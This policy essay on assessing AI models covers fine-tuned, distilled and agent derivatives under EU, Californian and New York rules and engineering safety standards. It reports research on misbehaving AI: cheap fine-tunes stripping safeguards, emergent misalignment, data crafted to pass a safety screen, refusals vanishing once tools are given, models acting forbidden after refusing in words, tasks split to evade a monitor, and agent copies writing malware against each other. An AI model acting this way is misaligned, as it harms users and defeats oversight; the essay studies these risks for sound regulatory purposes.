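*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that AI, once it starts improving itself, might need six more generations to become overwhelmingly capable. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step and wants the law to require a longer one.

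Two weeks is enough to run automated tests and perhaps a short attack on the safeguards before choosing a tier. It is half the four weeks that the EU's Code gives as appropriate for most external evaluations, and less than the three weeks METR's evaluator spent testing Anthropic's monitoring systems. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so the model could do harm in other internal work during those two weeks.

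As Häggström quotes it, the commitment expires on a fixed date, whatever testers have found by then. A waiting period meant to determine a model's tier would end when the assessors had enough evidence to assign one. It would also have a minimum length to stop the company from rushing them.

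## How obligations pass to fine-tuned and distilled models

If Birch trained its own model further, it would know what it had changed and could arrange the repeat tests. But if Birch licensed the model's weights to a company that makes hospital software, that company could fine-tune the model without telling the auditors. The auditors' findings would then describe a model that the company's customers never use. Someone has to decide which findings still apply to the derivative and who must check the rest.

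### Reused software

Under IEEE 1012, a reused component's integrity level depends on its new use. Suppose the developer of the insulin pump buys a motor-control program written for adjustable hospital beds. A fault that might be a nuisance in a bed could deliver an overdose in the pump, so the checkers assign the program level 4 and need evidence for every level 4 task.

The bed maker may never have produced that evidence. An annex to the 2004 edition lets the checkers make up for missing inputs, and IEEE lists the options from most to least desirable:

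1. Substitute other tasks that meet the same criteria, such as black-box testing or a review of the original developer's quality records.
2. Use other sources of information, such as the program's operating history, interviews with users, past audits and earlier verification results.
3. Reverse engineer the program to recover a rough version of its source code.
4. Build a prototype, or run an older system, and compare its results with those of the reused program.
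5. Combine circumstantial evidence, including engineering judgment.

Each option has weaknesses, so the annex suggests using several when the project needs high confidence. Black-box testing can't reveal an error that leaves no trace in the outputs. IEEE partly addresses this by suggesting limit checks in the surrounding software, so that the pump would reject any motor command above a safe dose. Earlier verification results can also mislead if the checkers apply them to a system that works under different conditions. If the checkers can't reach the appropriate level, the developer may still use the component, provided the project documents the risk and plans for it.

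ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a component built to assumed requirements before anyone has chosen a vehicle for it. For example, a chip maker might assume that the car will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal. The chip maker records this assumption, and each car maker must confirm that it holds. If a particular car takes 200 milliseconds, the chip's safety evidence doesn't cover that car until somebody changes the car or the chip, or shows that the delay is harmless.

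This arrangement would suit general-purpose AI models, whose developers also don't know where customers will use them. Birch could state that its safety case assumes a working biological filter and no further training on virology data. The hospital software company would then have to confirm both assumptions or get the affected tests repeated.

The Common Criteria has rules for security products that change after certification. The developer analyses the impact of each change. If the effect on security is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version. If it is major, evaluators examine the product again and reuse earlier results that still apply. The size of a change doesn't determine its effect on security, since altering one line of a password check could have a major effect and redesigning the help menu could have a minor one.

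### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use training compute as an indicator of such a change, and the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

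Modifiers often don't know the original figure. If they can't reasonably be expected to know it and can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Original training compute | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| With systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
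| General-purpose, without systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Under the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer used about 50 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train on more than about 17 trillion.

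Few modifications come close to making the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines describe the criterion as primarily forward-looking. A modifier that becomes a provider by changing a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for such models, including notification and risk assessment. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the modifier's documentation needs to cover only the modification.

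The rule can also leave a gap. The earlier model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the systemic-risk threshold. If another company trained it further with 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the extra training is only 22% of the original, so that company wouldn't become a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the criterion is only indicative and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment.

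The guidelines treat a further-trained model as the same model if the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, did the training. The provider's duty to assess systemic risk then continues throughout the model's life. It is less clear who made the change when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, but the guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor.

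The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, and the Commission has said its approach may change. The official page lists only the version of July 18, 2025.

### Distillation under the EU guidelines

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", often by using the teacher's answers as training data. The student can be much smaller and still learn many of the teacher's skills.

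The EU counts the compute used to generate a student's training data towards the student's total, unless the data is publicly accessible, but it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion parameters. Writing them takes 10^24 operations and training the student takes 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.6 × 10^24. The student falls well below the systemic-risk threshold, even if it has learned a lot from a teacher above it.

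The compute used to generate discarded data also counts. If the developer kept only a tenth of the teacher's output, generating the text would take 10^25 operations, and the student would cross the threshold. Training the same student on a public copy of the text would take only 6 × 10^23 operations. Its legal tier would depend on how selective the developer was and whether the data was public, neither of which shows how dangerous the student is. The Commission can still designate a distilled model based on its capabilities, but only after someone has noticed the model.

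### How California and New York count modifications

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Cedar, the imaginary developer, used 8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model. If it used another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning on that model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and Cedar would become a frontier developer. Because it earns $10 billion a year, it would enter the upper tier immediately.

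A company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model doesn't appear to inherit the original developer's compute total under SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule, and a company could double the compute used for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations without reaching California's threshold.

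The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a distilled model could fall in the same tier as the original at a twentieth of the cost. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the Act much closer to California's law, so companies can't assume that the distillation clause still applies in its 2025 form.

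### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The Code of Practice's exemption for similarly safe or safer models lets a provider rely on the assessment of an earlier model. The provider has to compare the two models separately for each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues set out the conditions in two stages.

The provider first needs a safe reference model. Either the model was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or a full assessment found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The provider must also know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

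The provider then compares the new model with the reference model:

- It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their tendencies or safeguards, may be likely to increase the risk materially.

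The provider must allow a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify the comparison in its Model Report. If the new model passes, the provider does not have to arrange external evaluation of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. A model that passes for every identified risk is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates. The provider must still evaluate the model internally.

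If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. This safeguard is sensible, but the newer model can stay in use in the meantime based on a comparison that no longer holds.

The exemption saves scarce evaluators from testing the same thing twice. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it. Also, a model that passes the comparison and completes the rest of its assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. If ten successive models each scored one point higher than the one before, and the provider dismissed every gain as measurement error, the tenth would score ten points above the only model that outsiders had examined. A firmer rule would require the provider to compare each new model with the last one that had an external evaluation.

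### Judging a derivative by its behaviour

A more direct approach is to test how far a modification has changed the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines two ways of doing this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned the study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

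One method scores each model in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences between the original and the derivative. If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 4 and the derivative scores 4, 3, 4 and 4.5, the distance between them is 1.5. When a model changes in stages and each ability keeps moving in the same direction, the distances of the stages sum to the total distance, so a company can't make a large change look small by dividing it up.

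The other method compares answers to individual questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers use a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 85% of the time and their accuracy alone would produce 70% agreement, their similarity score is 0.5. A score of 1 would mean they always agree with complete confidence.

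Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one. Individual answers are better at revealing narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are asked. That dependence can be useful to an assessor worried about a particular danger. A company could fine-tune a model to be far better at designing toxins and barely alter its broad scores, but questions about toxins would show the change.

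They also consider proxies that are easier to measure, including compute, cost, the amount of data and the number of parameters changed. None can be trusted without experiments, because some training methods change behaviour much more efficiently than others, and removing an ability is easier than adding one. They propose varying one method systematically across several models, measuring the change in behaviour, and setting a threshold only if the proxy predicts that change. The Commission's one-third rule is also a threshold on a proxy, but the guidelines cite no such experiments to support the fraction.

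The study does not set a threshold either, treating it as a policy choice. It also leaves for future work the important problem that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same.

### What a small fine-tune can undo

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove safeguards cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers rose from about 2% to 89%. That model is now obsolete, but later work has found similar weaknesses in newer ones.

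| Study | Model | Training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples of insecure code | Misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code |
| Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | Open-weight models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters | Several thousand examples of bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | Up to 40% misaligned answers |
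| Russinovich and colleagues (2026), *GRP-Obliteration* | gpt-oss-20b, among 15 models | One prompt asking for a fake news article | Harmful compliance on one benchmark rose from 13% to 93% |

Betley and colleagues' result is the most troubling for a rule based on size. They trained a model on code with security flaws, and it went on to praise the enslavement of humans by AI and give dangerous advice in ordinary conversation. When they used the same code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the broad misalignment disappeared. Both versions took nearly the same amount of compute to train, so compute couldn't have predicted which model would become dangerous.

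The fine-tuning also takes very little compute by the EU's measure. If each of 6,000 examples contained 500 tokens, training a 100-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations. If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold would be 10^25, more than five million times higher.

Distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on 10,000 of these sequences, named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it mainly concerns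 companies that train new models on the output of closely related ones.

Screening training data is therefore an unreliable substitute for testing the derivative model, so an auditor can't clear the model just because its data passed a filter. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude wrote training data intended to pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model. Claude could test its data against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play. This was a deliberate attack on a small model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary data would have the same effect.

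These experiments support treating safeguard and alignment results differently from capability results. A small fine-tune can easily undo refusals and good behaviour, so a derivative shouldn't inherit the original's safeguard or alignment results without new tests. Capability results carry over better, provided the assessors tested a version without safeguards and drew out its abilities well. Most small fine-tunes add little knowledge, but one that uses specialised data on a dangerous subject needs its own capability test. A short set of alignment and safeguard tests would take far less work than a full assessment and would catch the kinds of damage in the table.

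The "similarly safe or safer" test only partly fits this evidence. A model that has become deceptive might score no higher than its predecessor on capability benchmarks. Under the Code, providers should consider differences in a model's tendencies, but the condition covers only known differences, and a provider may not know of one unless it looks for it.

### Once the weights are public

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning request, monitor how people use the model and withdraw it. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

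Assessors can still examine the original developer before it publishes the weights, and this is their most important opportunity because publication is irreversible. They should test what the model can do after a determined attempt to misuse it, as OpenAI tried to do in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger version remained below OpenAI's High threshold even after being fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result is reassuring about the methods used, but somebody could develop a better method later, when withdrawing the weights would no longer help.

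After release, the original developer remains the provider under the EU guidelines. A website that only hosts the weights does not become one. The Code suggests that providers monitor software repositories, public forums and known malware to see how people use their models. This monitoring may reveal a dangerous derivative, but the provider can't make an unaffiliated developer submit it for testing.

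Regulators have more influence over companies that sell derivatives or run them for many customers, because these companies can be identified and located, control their own versions and can switch them off. A duty to run the short tests could depend on how many people use the derivative or whether the modifier removed safeguards, since a compute threshold would exempt nearly all derivatives. Assessment rules probably cannot reach an anonymous individual who retrains a model on a home computer.

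Public weights make independent assessment easier because researchers can download a derivative, test it and examine its internal workings without the developer's permission. A public institute could regularly test the most widely used derivatives and publish the results, although it would still lack the training data and company records that a deeper audit requires.

Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the protection of other models. The Code exempts a model from its security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption depends on overall capability, and the weaker model might still be better at one dangerous task.

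Birch's improved biological filter withstood the auditors' attacks, but if the weights were published, anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the filter out. The auditors would therefore have to judge the release as if the filter did not exist.

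## Agent systems built on an assessed model

A customer can make Birch's model more dangerous without changing its weights. Suppose the auditors tested the model by asking it questions, and the customer then gives it passwords, tools and a job that runs for a week. A mistake that produced a line of text somebody could ignore during the audit could delete a database in the customer's system.

Long tasks also create more chances for something to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1% in a ten-step conversation and about 63% in a 1,000-step task.

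### Severity and control in a military standard

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, can be used to grade such differences. The current edition is version E, as amended in September 2023 (GlobalSpec, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) links those changes to a plan for reducing harm to civilians and reports that a working group has found 62 gaps that a future edition might fill. The rules below come from the original *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in May 2012.

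According to the standard, it is difficult at best to determine how likely a single software function is to fail. For software, the standard therefore combines severity with the degree of control instead of with probability. Each cell below gives the resulting software criticality index. Index 1 is the most demanding, the reverse of IEEE's numbering.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
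|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody can reliably step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
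| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Catastrophic harm includes a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal harm includes an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, or a loss of at least $100,000.

The index determines the level of rigor, meaning how broad and deep the checks must be. Index 5 requires no further checks, and index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires in-depth testing and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

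A project that skips this work must record the gap as a risk, rated high at index 1 and low at index 4. Its manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A similar rule for AI would make someone answerable for each assessment a company skips.

### One model in three settings

The standard defines control as control over hardware. The example below extends this definition to anything the software can change, so that it can apply to a coding agent. Three organisations use Birch's model with identical weights.

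| Setting | Worst plausible accident | Degree of control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant that answers staff questions about equipment manuals | A minor injury (marginal) | Influential, because engineers check the manual before starting work | 4 |
| Coding agent that changes a retailer's live payment software | An outage costing $3 million (critical) | Semi-autonomous, because a separate monitor has time to reverse a bad change | 2 |
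| Agent that schedules maintenance at a power plant and switches equipment off and on | The death of a technician (catastrophic) | Autonomous, because it could restore power to a pump while someone is working inside | 1 |

The chat assistant needs only safety-specific tests, while the plant agent needs every kind of analysis in the standard. Yet the training compute, the developer's capability tier and the EU's systemic-risk designation are the same in all three settings.

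The organisations can change the index by redesigning their systems. If the retailer removed the monitor, its agent would move to index 1. If the retailer added independent backups and an engineer had to approve every change, the agent would move to index 3. Approval provides little protection, however, if the engineer approves 300 changes a day without reading them.

Moving out of index 1 is harder for the plant. An independent lock that could stop the agent in time would make the agent semi-autonomous, but the index would still be 1 because a failure could kill someone. To reach index 2, the plant would need redundant protection and a person to complete each command. If the agent only suggested a schedule to a planner, its index would be 3.

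The standard doesn't fit AI perfectly, because reviewers can read the code that connects the model to the plant's controls but can't read the model's billions of weights in the same way. The plant would probably have to record the incomplete code analysis as a high risk, which seems accurate.

*MIL-STD-882E* also defines accidents as unintentional, so its index does not cover deliberate misuse. Birch's model could help someone make a known biological weapon if its filter failed, even in the chat assistant at index 4. The setting should therefore add to the assessment that the model's capability tier requires, and never reduce it.

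### Mistaking a part for the whole

An assessor can be right about one AI system and wrong about the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it.

Developers keep many versions of a model, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, and an assessor may overlook some of them. A favourable audit of Birch's public chatbot would provide little evidence about an internal agent that can alter Birch's training code.

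Configuration drift can make a correct finding outdated. A company might add a tool, relax a filter or send some requests to a different model at busy times without changing the weights. If the retailer lets its coding agent issue refunds in March, a February audit no longer describes the system. Because a system takes the level of its highest-level element, one dangerous tool can raise the level of the whole agent.

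Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that used Claude to divide an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave the tasks to other Claude agents. A monitor that judged each task separately had little basis for flagging any of them. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep the system's risk low.

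Finally, security may be strong at one boundary and weak at another. A company might protect its public service with logins and usage limits but guard its weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

### Refusals that disappear when a model gets tools

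Several recent experiments show that a model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to its actions. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests, first in ordinary chat, then with instructions written for an agent added, then with relevant tools also available, and finally with an instruction to use those tools. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

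| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools available | Order to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Agent instructions alone made little difference to how often the models refused, but all eight refused less once tools were available, even though the researchers had told them to reply in conversation. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used an AI judge to score the chats but looked for particular tool calls in the other conditions.

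In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in matching chat and tool versions. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden action when it had tools. Safety reminders in the instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Frontier models have this problem too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports 17,420 tests with simulated tools on six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some models refused in words but took the forbidden action anyway, including 219 times when the instructions stressed safety. Depending on how the instructions were worded, the share of runs without a forbidden action varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Software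 that blocked forbidden actions reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted those actions just as often as they did without it.

A builder can also restore much of the lost protection. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in a basic agent. With a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse, both models refused more than 90% of them and still completed nearly all the harmless tasks.

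### How much the scaffold changes ability

Evidence on capability is more mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a software benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In another comparison, cited by *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the same model scored 52.1% with one scaffold and 57.8% with another, and one scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens as the other.

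*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three newer open-weight models on 642 tasks with three scaffolds and found a much smaller effect. The scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a model solved a task, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task itself. The scaffold had more effect on token use, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another.

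These results can all be correct, because the effect depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the second estimate is very uncertain. An assessor should therefore try several scaffolds to find out what a model can do, but should test the power plant's agent with the scaffold the plant uses.

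### Teams of agents

Testing one copy of a model can also miss what many copies do together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, starting from some results of an earlier proof. In that earlier project, the agents failed until researchers gave them a better system for tracking shared work.

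A larger team of agents can find more vulnerabilities without working more efficiently. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used four times as many tokens and searched more widely. In the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. The total still matters to an assessor because an attacker with enough money can buy the extra tokens.

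Teams also behave in ways that a single agent can't. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to each rewrite one program in a different language, without telling them about one another. The copies locked each other out and wrote malware to protect their own work. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

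Agents that serve different people have trouble with everyday tasks too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups that shared things such as a budget or a food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

### Who owes the assessment

The EU's AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. The model's provider must tell system builders about the model's capabilities and limits, and keeps the duties for systemic risk. For high-risk systems, the Act will add duties for the system's provider, such as risk management, and for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

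The power plant's agent might not count as high-risk. The Act's high-risk category includes safety components used in supplying electricity, which its preamble describes as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. A maintenance scheduler may not fit that description, even though its mistakes could kill people. If the agent were high-risk, Article 43 would generally let its provider check compliance without an outside body.

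The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models have no separate category for agents. A company that adds tools without further training doesn't appear to become the model's provider, because the guidelines' one-third rule measures training compute.

The EU's Code of Practice covers part of the gap. Signatories accept that their risk assessments should include the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model and the computing power available when it runs. They must evaluate the model in conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. Birch could foresee that customers would build coding agents but could hardly anticipate the wiring of a particular power plant.

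The best reason to leave agents to deployers is that the plant's engineers know which pump could kill someone and can limit the agent's permissions or add a lock. Birch would have to study thousands of workplaces to learn as much, and might forbid useful applications to avoid the work.

Most deployers can't assess the model inside the agent. They lack the version without safeguards, the training records and often the expertise. Testing teams of agents is also expensive. A team of Claude Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens in one pass through the 74 scenarios in *Worse Together*. If every deployer ran such tests, they would repeat much of the same work and compete for the same few assessors.

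Companies that deploy the same model separately could also miss a weakness their agents share. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents built on one model chose the same name for their code branch. If many companies' agents made the same bad decision at once, each company might see only an isolated fault. Anderson adds that developers' published assessments rarely test groups of agents.

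A workable rule would give each test to the party best able to run it.

| Party | What it would owe |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Tests with several scaffolds, common tools and teams of agents, and a statement of the tools, permissions and task lengths that the results cover |
| Agent builder | Tests of the complete agent for forbidden actions, repeated after material changes to its tools, instructions or filters |
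| Deployer | Ratings of severity and control for its own setting, a check that it meets the other parties' conditions, and an external assessment at index 1 |

Whoever goes beyond a stated condition would be responsible for the missing tests, as with a car chip used outside its maker's assumptions. If Birch had tested only day-long tasks, the plant would have to either arrange longer tests before running its agent for a week or restart the agent each day.

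This division works less well when agents from several organisations interact, because nobody controls the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), an Australian government report, therefore sets out governance tiers and deals separately with agents under "singular governance". The division also fails when one company fills all three roles, as AI developers do when they use their own agents internally. No customer or supplier can then question the company's tests, so an outside assessor has to examine the complete agent as well as the model.
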